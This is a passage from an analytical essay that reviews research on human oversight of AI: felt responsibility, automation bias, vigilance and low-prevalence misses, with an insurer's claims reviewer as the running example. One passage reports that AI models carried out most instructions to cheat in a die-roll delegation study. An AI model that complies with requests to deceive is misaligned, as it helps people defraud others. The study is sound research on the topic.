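Douer and Meyer accept that their average doesn't apply to single events, and they offer two other measures for these in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023). One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable their action was.

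In Douer and Meyer's worked example, an alarm alone would make a fault 72% likely, while the operator's own observations would put the chance at 1%. Combining the two properly gives 8%, so she ignores the alarm, but the fault turns out to be real. They calculate that she supplied 79% of the information and that her decision was entirely reasonable. She played a large causal part in a bad outcome but did nothing wrong, and the average share cannot show that combination.

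One weakness of the reasonableness measure is that its result depends on the units used for payoffs, because it compares actions through an exponential function of their payoffs. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, the worse of two nearly equal actions scores 78%. With the same payoffs expressed in units a tenth of the size, it would score about 9%.

A more serious problem for judging overseers is that both measures start from the information the person had when she decided. A reviewer who skipped a file she had time to read could still score as perfectly reasonable for following the recommendation.

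In one situation that Douer described to the dairy's staff, an alert indicated that a tank was empty, and the operator immediately flushed it, ruining about 2,000 litres of milk. The shift manager, who was out of the control room, had filled the tank only half an hour earlier, and a full tank normally lasts about four hours. The operator's calculated share was still zero, but a phone call to the manager might have shown that the alert was almost certainly false. Whether the operator should have called depends on how busy he was and whether he had any reason to be suspicious, and the calculated share, which is an average, leaves out both.

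### The value of a rare veto

Suppose a reviewer agrees with the software in 998 of 1,000 cases and overturns two of the 200 denials it recommended. Her share of the outcome is about 0.02. It would be the same whether the two patients' scans revealed tumours in time or she had picked the two cases at random and neither patient needed a scan.

The formula undervalues her veto because it measures how often her choices depart from the machine's, not what is at stake in each case. The severity of mistakes affects the result only by changing when a rational person would overrule the machine. The share is therefore a poor guide to whether an insurer should keep its reviewers, especially if the software's mistakes are rare but severe.

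Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring results in payoffs. They compare the person's actual decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same two recommendations, the person's and the AI's. They then distinguish losses caused by relying on the AI too much or too little from losses caused by relying on it in the wrong cases. Two reviewers who each overturn ten denials could have identical human shares, even if one helps patients by correcting the ten worst mistakes and the other reverses ten correct decisions.

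Someone has to assign the payoffs, and an insurer and a patient would probably disagree about how bad it is to miss a tumour. Someone also has to find out which decisions were wrong, which is difficult when a patient was never scanned and the result is unknown. But even rough estimates would be more informative than the share alone. A reviewer who saves two patients in a thousand cases is right to think that she usually makes no difference, but she has to read all thousand files to find those two patients.

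## Whether people hold themselves or the machine responsible

A claims reviewer who rarely changes the outcome may still blame herself for letting a mistaken denial through, while a colleague who reads every file may blame the software for the same mistake. People have to divide responsibility whenever they share a task, and psychologists have studied how human groups do this since the 1960s.

### The computer as a member of the group

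In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom, where they heard a recording of someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four other students were listening. Darley and Latané attributed the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could act instead.

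People also tend to put less effort into a shared task, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. In 1979 Latané and two colleagues asked people to shout as loudly as they could. When people wrongly believed that five others were shouting with them, they made about a quarter less noise than they did alone. Later experiments found less loafing when people knew that someone could measure each person's output.

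In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka suggested that a computer might act like one more member of a group. If they are right, a claims reviewer will feel that the duty to catch mistakes belongs partly to the software, so she may check less carefully.

The analogy is imperfect. A bystander can hope that someone else will call an ambulance, but the software that recommended a denial won't recheck it, so the reviewer can at most believe that the recommendation was right. Software also can't feel guilty, apologise or lose its job over a mistake, as a colleague can. If people share responsibility only with those who can bear it, the reviewer might feel more responsible working with a machine than with a colleague.

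### What people mean when they blame a computer

Some people say they hold computers responsible. Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, interviewed 29 male computer science students about two imagined accidents. In one, a computer error gave a cancer patient too much radiation, and in the other, a computer wrongly rejected a qualified job applicant. About a fifth of the students consistently blamed the computer. While 83% thought that computers could make decisions or have intentions, most of this group said that such decisions or intentions were different from human ones.

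The students' reasons suggest that they meant different things by blaming a computer and blaming a person. Of their reasons for blaming the computer, 96% referred to its part in the events that led to the harm. When they blamed people, 80% of their reasons were about someone falling below a reasonable standard, for example through negligence. The students who blamed the computer may therefore have mostly meant causal responsibility, as when someone says a faulty valve was responsible for a flood.

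Friedman and Millett also varied who supervised the computer. In one version of the radiation accident nobody intervened, in another a hospital orderly operated the machine, and in a third the patient's doctor oversaw it. Blame for the computer did not differ significantly between the versions. But at most six students blamed it in any version, so only a very large difference would have been significant.

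Later research with larger samples also finds that people are willing to call machines morally responsible. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, people in the United States, Japan and Germany judged a robot pilot's action about as wrong as the same action by a human pilot and, on average, rated the robot's moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale. *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine* reports that people blame an AI more when they see it as having a mind. Its scenarios included an AI that exposed children to violent videos and one that gave high-status people priority for COVID-19 vaccines.

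Most philosophers would say these people are mistaken if they mean it literally, because on the dominant accounts a moral agent must have certain abilities, such as those of a normal adult human, and computers lack them. For oversight, though, whether people are right about the machine matters less than whether blaming it makes them feel less responsible. It needn't, because two parties can each be fully to blame for the same thing, as when two burglars rob a house together. The reviewer could likewise blame the software and still think that she should have caught the mistake.

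### A drone with one button left

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether overseers feel less responsible when software narrows their choices. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten short videos. Thirty seconds into each one, a sound signaled an emergency, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

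An AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Participants could choose from all six actions, four, two or only one, depending on their group. In the first nine videos, the AI left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, because Faas and colleagues wanted all participants to experience at least one crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the sentence "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

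People with only one possible action felt less responsible than each of the other groups. They also gave lower ratings when asked whether they had caused the crash, could have prevented it, understood it, or foreseen it. Having two actions instead of six made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. Having some choice seemed to matter much more than the number of options.

The people with one action also decided fastest and were the most accurate. This is to be expected, since the only button they could press in the first nine videos was the right one. We can therefore learn little from their speed about whether they cared less.

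Their weaker feeling of responsibility looks warranted, because the AI had chosen the action for them and rejecting it would not have saved the drone. The people with more choice may have been the ones who misjudged their position, since nothing they could have done in the last video would have prevented the crash either. They could not have known this, so it was reasonable for them to suspect that they had picked the wrong button.

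They may also have felt more responsible because of earlier crashes. They had made more mistakes in the first nine videos, so some had probably already crashed the drone by choosing badly, and they may have been thinking partly of those failures when they answered the questions about "the crash". The people with one action could hardly have crashed it before the end. Asking about responsibility after each video would have separated these explanations better.

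Faas and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how often participants rejected every available action. They report 22, 11, 6 and 11 rejections in the groups with one, two, four and six actions, which add up to 50, but later give the total as 44 out of 2,800 decisions. The 2,800 is also too high, because the final sample of 274 people could have made only 2,740 decisions. Rejections were rare whichever figures are right, and the discrepancies don't affect the main result.

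A more important inconsistency is in how responsible people judged the AI to be. According to the abstract, these judgments did not differ between groups, but the results include a significant difference between people with one action and people with six, so it is unclear whether people who felt less responsible held the AI more responsible instead.

Faas and colleagues think that their participants treated the AI as a moral agent, because they held it about as responsible as its developer. The answers may not support that conclusion. Participants rated the sentence "The system was responsible for the crash of the drone", and someone could agree with it because the system helped to cause the accident, which is why Friedman and Millett's students blamed computers.

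The claims reviewer can approve a denial or override it, so she is more like the people who had two actions left than those who had one. But her software recommends an answer, whereas the AI in this experiment never told people which of the remaining actions to take. That recommendation could reduce her felt responsibility even though she can still choose either option.

### Advice before an attack

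In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) studied people who received advice but kept full control of the decision. Thirty-six cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone pilots and repeatedly decided whether to attack. Some scenarios were easy, such as a group of enemies with no civilians nearby. In the hard ones, an attack could hurt civilians, but holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 15 seconds or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI recommendation.

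After each decision, participants saw the outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 for "not at all" to 100 for "fully". The average was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. They also felt slightly less responsible when they had only 4 seconds, averaging 71 rather than 73.

The six-point drop with the AI is statistically reliable but small on a 200-point scale, and the participants still felt largely responsible. The drop may also be partly warranted, since good advice reduces a person's own contribution.

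The weaker feeling of responsibility had no obvious effect on what participants did. The only influence Salatino and colleagues report on how often participants attacked is the type of scenario. This is only limited evidence that participants were as careful with the AI, because they could have thought less carefully and still attacked equally often.

*Split-Second Decisions* describes an experiment with a very similar task in which some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Cadets and officers again felt less responsible with the AI, and its presence made them more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations. But they may have followed the bad advice because they trusted the AI, regardless of how responsible they felt. They also seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made a mistake, probably upwards. If so, they regained some of it in the cases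 where an overseer is most needed.

### Sharing a mistake with an AI or a colleague

People may feel more responsible when they work with an AI than when they work with another person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants. Everyone read about a bank employee who handled loan applications in a two-member team with either an AI system or another employee. An internal investigation then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or approving loans that customers couldn't repay. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault.

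Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two team members. A score of 100 meant that the human they were rating had all the responsibility, and 0 meant that the partner had it all. Some participants imagined themselves on the team, while others judged an employee they read about.

| Study | Whose responsibility | Partner was an AI | Partner was a person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
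| 1 | Participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2, serious mistake | Another employee's | 65.6 | 51.4 | 14.2 |
| 2, minor mistake | Another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | Participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | Participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |
| 4 | Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |

Participants held the human more responsible in every comparison when the partner was an AI. The largest difference may be 13 points rather than 14, because Nyilasy and colleagues give one of the averages as 65.6 in a table and 64.6 in the text. They did not preregister the studies, so nobody can check whether they chose their analyses in advance. Still, a similar result in four samples is unlikely to be due to chance, but every story was about lending.

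Participants shifted less responsibility to a computer than to a colleague, which suggests that they did not treat it as simply another group member. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as having little autonomy, since it works within limits that others have set, and therefore regard the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden its output.

In the second study, participants rated the human as much more autonomous than the AI, and in a statistical analysis this difference accounted for a little under half of the effect. But participants rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility, so they may have decided that the human was to blame and then rated autonomy to match.

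The fourth study tested whether people held the AI less responsible because they thought it had less of a mind. Participants did think the AI had less of a mind, but their ratings of the partner's mind did not significantly predict how they divided responsibility. This seems to conflict with *It's the AI's fault, not mine*. However, the AI in that research committed the violation itself and had no human teammate, so people may have been answering a different question.

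The slider makes these results hard to interpret as measurements of how responsible people felt, because every point taken from the AI went automatically to the human. A participant who thought a computer can't be morally responsible for anything had to move the slider towards herself, even if she didn't feel particularly guilty. She also couldn't assign any responsibility to the bank's managers or the AI's developers. Faas and colleagues took their questions from the same 2004 study of people working with robots that Nyilasy and colleagues drew on, but they asked about each party separately, so participants could hold everyone responsible or no one.

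Participants also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. In the first study, scores had a standard deviation of 33 points among people with an AI partner and 24 among those with a human partner. If the scores had been spread evenly from 0 to 100, the standard deviation would have been 29. Many participants with an AI partner must therefore have put nearly all the responsibility on themselves or nearly all of it on the AI. An insurer might find the same split among its reviewers, in which case the average would describe few of them.

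Nyilasy and colleagues argue that participants had no good reason to take more than half of the responsibility, because the story didn't say who had made the mistake. But an even split is right only if an AI can bear moral responsibility as a colleague can. If it can't, the participants who took a larger share may have been closer to the truth, although some of that share probably belonged to people the slider left out.

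### Giving a machine a vague goal

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured what people did instead of how responsible they said they felt. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and, for each roll, earned as many cents as the number they reported. Reporting a six every time would earn about 25 cents more, on average, than telling the truth.

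Köbis and colleagues ran the experiment twice, first with 597 people and then with 801. Some participants reported die rolls themselves, and others left the reporting to a machine that they could instruct in one of three ways. In the second version, people could choose whether to use the machine, and about half did. The two versions had almost the same results.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Participants who were honest |
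|---|---|---|
| Participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Machine | Specified what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Machine | Chose example data to train it | About 50% |
| Machine | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because they let people avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. People who write rules for the machine have to state the lie, for example by telling it to report a six whenever the die shows a one. If they instead turn the dial towards profit, they never have to mention a false number, because the machine works out how to cheat, and they can tell themselves that they only asked it to do well.

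This doesn't explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people had to spell out the rules, a drop that Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Perhaps it fell because a rule requires only one dishonest decision, made in advance, whereas someone who reports the rolls herself has to lie each time. Some people who set the dial in the middle may also not have thought of it as a request to lie. But the result held when Köbis and colleagues changed the labels to describe only how much the machine should prioritise profit.

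In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". This sounds much like Cummings's moral buffer. However, Köbis and colleagues found no clear pattern when they asked participants about their moral emotions. The experiments therefore show that people cheat more when they give a machine a vague goal, but not that they feel less responsible for the cheating.

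The vagueness of the instructions seems to matter more than whether they go to a machine or a person. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human assistant and an AI, they requested cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, with no clear difference between the two. In a similar experiment about taxes, people asked the AI to declare 83% of their income and the human to declare 85%, a statistically significant but very small difference.

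Human assistants carried out only about 25–40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 60–95%. An assistant who refuses also forces the person to confront what she has asked for, which a compliant machine does not do. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date, so current ones may behave differently.

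The people in these experiments instruct a machine, whereas an overseer checks what it has produced, so the experiments are more relevant to the insurer's managers than to the reviewer. A manager who would never write "deny scans to patients who need them" might still tell engineers to configure the software to cut spending on scans by a tenth. The reviewer sees a patient's name beside an explicit recommendation to deny, even if the one-line reason for it is vague.

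In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 of real money between themselves and another person, and could spend extra time to have ChatGPT carry out the transfer. Those who involved ChatGPT gave significantly less and were more likely to attribute responsibility to it. But participants chose whether to involve it, so those who already planned to keep more of the money may have been more likely to do so.

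Hüholt and Szech ran two experiments with 5,639 people who faced a real decision about a donation. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate, and they delegated significantly more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person. Delegating made them feel less responsible, and the effect was larger when the delegate was an AI. When the stakes were real, participants also adjusted their beliefs about the AI's abilities in ways that could justify delegating.

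### Why the results differ

Salatino and colleagues found that people felt less responsible when working with an AI than when working alone, while Nyilasy and colleagues found that people took more responsibility when working with an AI than with another person. These results could both be right, because people might feel most responsible when they decide alone, slightly less with an AI, and least with a colleague. In that case, people do treat a computer as a member of the group, but they shift less responsibility to it than they would to a person.

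Other evidence fits this order. In one of Caspar and colleagues' experiments, people who ordered shocks through a robot felt more responsible than those who ordered them through a person. Observers also hold someone slightly more responsible, by about two points, for following an AI's advice than a human's, according to *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025). But none of these studies measured how responsible people felt in all three situations, so the order is a guess based on different tasks.

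Hüholt and Szech's participants felt less responsible after delegating to an AI than after delegating to a person, which goes against Nyilasy and colleagues' result. This may be because they had handed over the whole decision, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues' participants imagined a human who worked alongside the AI and could presumably have overruled it. If people feel responsible beside a machine because they could have stopped it, they should feel less responsible once they have given up that power.

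How much real choice people had also explains why Salatino and colleagues found a much smaller change than Faas and colleagues did. Salatino's cadets could ignore the AI, whereas Faas's participants had only one useful action available. Outsiders seem to judge responsibility in a similar way. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) found that observers held a fictional legal reviewer less responsible as the AI did more of the work and the reviewer had less power to intervene. On this evidence, a claims reviewer with enough time and full authority should keep most of her sense of responsibility.

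Whether people have anything to lose may also matter. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants had nothing to lose by accepting blame for a loan they had never approved, and accepting it may have made them feel like decent people. Hüholt and Szech's participants had a real decision to make, and some of them seem to have found reasons to pass it on. The crashes and attacks in the drone experiments were simulated, and even the people who cheated in the die-roll experiments stood to gain only pennies.

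A reviewer whose mistake has delayed a cancer diagnosis is in a different position from all of these people. She could lose her job if she admits fault, so she has a strong motive to blame the software, at least in public. She has also harmed a real patient, and the guilt of some drone crew members suggests she might blame herself even if she could have done little to prevent it.

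## Why overseers miss the machine's errors

A claims reviewer may feel fully responsible for a patient and still let a mistaken denial through. She may be at the end of a long shift, have seen so few mistakes that she no longer expects one, or rely on the software's recommendation instead of reading the file closely. Fading attention, rare errors and reliance on automation can each make a conscientious person miss things, and psychologists have mostly studied them in separate experiments. Before we blame a missed error on a moral buffer, we need to know how much these more ordinary processes explain.

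### Attention over a long watch

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying in 1943 why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. In experiments he published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps for up to two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, where vigilance means a sustained readiness to notice rare events that call for action.

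Researchers still disagree about the cause. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* divides the theories into two main types: those in which watching is hard work that uses up mental resources, and those in which it is so undemanding that the mind wanders. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the related question of whether people become worse at telling signals from other events or just more reluctant to report them. Late in the afternoon, a claims reviewer might overlook a worrying line in a doctor's letter, or she might see it and decide that it isn't worth an argument. Only the second mistake sounds like a loss of felt responsibility, though tiredness could also explain it.

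*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Mackworth's results support this for attention during a single watch, but they don't show a lasting loss of skill.

The vigilance decrement may also matter less for the claims reviewer than for a radar operator. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in vigilance experiments look for signals that soon disappear, whereas a radiologist can study an X-ray for as long as she likes. The reviewer's files also stay on the screen. She would be more like Mackworth's volunteers if she could only veto denials and had to spot the bad ones as they went out.

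### Errors that hardly ever appear

In North American breast cancer screening, only three or four women in 1,000 have cancer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this rarity makes radiologists miss cancers they could otherwise find. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, so half the cases they saw had cancer.

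The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of cancers in their everyday work than in the special session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts the everyday miss rate as high as 30%. In laboratory searches, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when a tenth of the images or fewer contain one.

A loss of felt responsibility does not easily explain this result. In the clinic, the radiologists presumably believed that each X-ray belonged to a patient waiting for an answer. In the special session they were taking part in a study, so if anything they had less reason to feel responsible, yet they found more of the cancers.

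One explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which more than a third of the cancers that radiologists missed were in areas they had never looked at directly. But haste doesn't fully explain the misses, because Wolfe and his colleagues found that forcing people to respond more slowly did not help. *Errors in visual search* concludes that when a target is clearly visible, misses may be almost completely random, so someone who overlooks it once could easily see it the next time.

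If these findings carry over to claims files, better software would make the reviewer worse at finding its mistakes. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, one program makes 100 mistakes and she catches 80, while a better program makes ten and she catches six. The share of mistakes she misses doubles from 20% to 40%, but the number she misses falls from 20 to four. An insurer that looked only at the share would conclude that oversight had got worse, although patients would be much better off.

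### Silence and bad advice

Rare errors are hard to find even when nobody offers an opinion about the case. Software adds another difficulty, automation bias, which means relying on the machine without using available contrary information. This can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows the software's wrong advice, for example by confirming a denial that the file contradicts. In an error of omission, she misses something the software didn't flag, such as a doctor's description of a fast-growing lump in a request the software failed to mark as urgent.

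The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. In a simple flight simulation, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

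In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes what appears to be the same experiment. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.9 instructions followed | No instructions to follow |
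| All 100 | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for those without it, and followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) presented these figures as a warning about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall, because it helped them more on ordinary events than it hurt them on the rest. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it fails and how bad the failures are, since one ignored engine fire could destroy an aircraft that would survive many late radio calls.

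The students followed the aid even though they expected it to make mistakes. They guessed that it was right about 81–82% of the time, when it was actually right about 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in giving instructions. They were probably saving their attention for the joystick, which required it constantly. Researchers call this kind of reduced monitoring complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews studies in which complacency appeared when people had other tasks to attend to. It affected experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate it. Automation bias can also occur when people have only one task, such as reading a scan.

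Professional pilots made similar mistakes. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a simulator study from the early 1990s in which three-quarters of pilots followed an automated checklist's instruction to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. A quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. Aviation Today reports that in another simulation, almost all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they had five other indicators to check. They later said that the warning alone would not have been enough reason to shut it down.

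In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" expected warning signs that had not been there. These pilots may have believed that they had checked. If so, asking overseers whether they verified a recommendation is a poor way to find out.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the weak kind, someone follows the machine without consulting the contrary evidence. An example is a reviewer who never opens the patient's file, which they think can amount to negligence. In the strong kind, someone knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway, as when a reviewer reads in the file that the patient qualifies for a scan but confirms the denial because she assumes the software must be right. Opening the file more often would help only with the weak kind. Jovchevski and colleagues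 don't count mistakes that people make under an unreasonable workload as automation bias, since the problem is then the work rather than the overseer's judgment.

Alberdi et al. (2009) make a related objection to the word "over-reliance", which researchers often use for omission errors. The word implies that someone missed a problem because she trusted the computer too much, but she could have missed it for other reasons. The gap between 41% and 3% in the students' experiment shows that the aid made a difference, but not whether the students trusted it too much, divided their attention sensibly or felt that the gauges were no longer their job.

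### Teachers and an unfair mark

These experiments used simple aids that announced events on a screen. More recent ones test whether experts correct an AI's judgments. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's work that someone had supposedly already marked. The mark was always 5 out of 10, which was wrong. For half the teachers, a checklist showed that four of the student's five answers were correct, so the right mark was 8. For the other half, only one answer was correct, so the right mark was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an automated grading system, then measured how far the teacher's own mark was from the right one.

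| Mark under review | Average error left, colleague's mark | Average error left, AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Three points too generous | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, the teachers left more of the error in place if they thought an AI had made it. The gap was 0.30 points after adjusting for differences between the teachers, and Goulas and colleagues' headline figure of 22% comes from this adjusted gap. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The effect is statistically reliable but modest. The teachers left about half of the three-point error in place under either label, so they were poor at correcting a colleague's harsh mark too, even with a checklist.

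When the mark was too generous, the AI label made no significant difference, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect in either direction. But Goulas and colleagues also compared the harsh and generous cases directly and found a significant difference, so the direction of the error does seem to matter. For an insurer, harsh errors are the worrying ones, because a wrongful denial is a harsh mistake.

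Overseers who say they distrust their software may still defer to it. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, says that the teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was about −1.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes a machine look competent, but their evidence is weak. The teachers rated the marker's qualities only after they had chosen their own mark, so they may have been justifying that choice. Goulas and colleagues are also inconsistent, because they report that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in the harsh case but later attribute the effect to the AI's higher perceived ability.

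In the study's statistical analysis, teachers' ratings of how responsible the original marker was for the mark accounted for nearly half of the AI label's effect on harsh marks. These ratings don't show how responsible the teachers themselves felt, since a teacher could hold the AI accountable for its mark and still regard the final grade as entirely her own decision. The task also had no consequences for any real student.

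### Choosing which ideas to reject

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 early-stage innovations. According to an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), 72 of the screeners were experts and 156 were community volunteers, and the researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs innovation competitions. Some screeners worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

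Across 3,002 decisions, people with AI advice were 19% more likely to agree with the AI, especially when it recommended rejecting an idea. They relied on it more when it gave rationales, and persuasive, consistent rationales had the most influence. But both groups with AI advice made better decisions than people who worked alone. The whole rise in agreement therefore shouldn't be treated as automation bias, since much of it may have been a sensible response to useful advice.

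The rationales increased agreement without improving decisions any more than recommendations alone did, and Lane and colleagues found signs that they led people to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the research, says that only the recommendations without rationales improved decisions. The researchers' abstract is the better source, but the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about how much the rationales helped.

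The claims reviewer's software also gives a reason for each denial. If the explanation is well written, she could feel that she has examined the case when she has only read the reasons for denying it. She may feel no less responsible, and might confirm the denial with a clear conscience because she thinks she has done her job.

### When a file seems worth opening

So far, fatigue, rarity and trust can explain the missed errors without any loss of felt responsibility. A simple model shows how responsibility could enter as well. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose the reviewer opens a file when

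w × p × d × L > c

w is the share of the harm she feels responsible for, from 0 to 1, and p is the chance that the software is wrong. d is the chance that she catches a mistake by reading the file, given that there is one. L is the loss a mistake causes, and c is the burden of reading the file, including her time and effort.

Suppose the software is wrong in 1% of cases, an overseer would catch half of its mistakes by reading the files, each mistake costs $5,000, and reading a file costs $10. Let w be the share of the harm that she feels is hers. If w is 1, reading a file seems worth $25 to her, so she reads it. If w falls to 0.3, reading it seems worth only $7.50, so she presses "approve" without reading. She stops reading files when w drops below 0.4, because reading one then seems worth less than the $10 it costs.

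Other changes would have exactly the same effect on what she does.

| What has changed | w | p | d | What opening the file seems worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1% | 50% | $25 |
| She feels less responsible | 0.3 | 1% | 50% | $7.50 |
| The software makes fewer mistakes | 1 | 0.3% | 50% | $7.50 |
| She is too tired to read well | 1 | 1% | 15% | $7.50 |

A manager who saw only that she had stopped opening files could not tell which of these cases applied, and they call for different responses. If the software is wrong in only 0.3% of cases, skipping the files is reasonable on these numbers, because reading 1,000 of them would cost $10,000 and prevent $7,500 of harm. If she is tired, she needs a break. But if she has merely stopped feeling responsible, reading 1,000 files would still cost $10,000 but prevent $25,000 of harm, so her lack of concern causes a net loss of $15,000.

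Economists have made similar arguments about the quality of AI. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which people have less reason to pay attention as an AI improves, so a better AI can lead to worse combined results. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations must spend more to motivate overseers as AI becomes more reliable. In the illustration, the fall in p is enough to cause the problem, however responsible the overseer feels.

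Under this model, a small loss of felt responsibility would often change nothing. If w drops from 1 to 0.5, opening the file still seems worth $12.50, and she still reads it. The six-point drop on a 200-point scale that Salatino and colleagues found among military cadets might matter only for files that were barely worth opening. Felt responsibility would also matter less if she thought a mistake could kill someone, since L would then be so large that even a small w would make her check. But she would have to know the stakes, and a summary screen may hide them.

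People don't do this calculation before every click, and the model leaves out habit. It also treats opening a file as the only decision. A reviewer who feels less responsible might still open every file but read less carefully, which would lower d instead.

### Is felt responsibility the cause?

The most direct evidence for a link comes from Skitka's students, who made more errors the more strongly they agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. These are fairly strong, but they come from 39 people who answered after the task, so students who had left the gauges to the aid may simply have been describing what they had done. Students also made more errors if they believed that the aid improved their accuracy, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.59, so trust explains the pattern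 about as well as responsibility does.

The 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues also found that those who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this link only in a later analysis. When they tried to make some pilots accountable, it had no significant effect on performance. Feeling accountable may have made pilots more careful, but careful pilots may also be more likely to feel accountable.

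The AI in *Split-Second Decisions* could likewise have made cadets feel less responsible and follow bad advice without one change causing the other.

Skitka also tested whether a second person would help. In a later experiment with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the individuals. Perhaps each student in a pair relied on the other. Or they may have been busy, since the co-pilots also had a sheet of multiplication problems to work through and the pilots still had to use the joystick.

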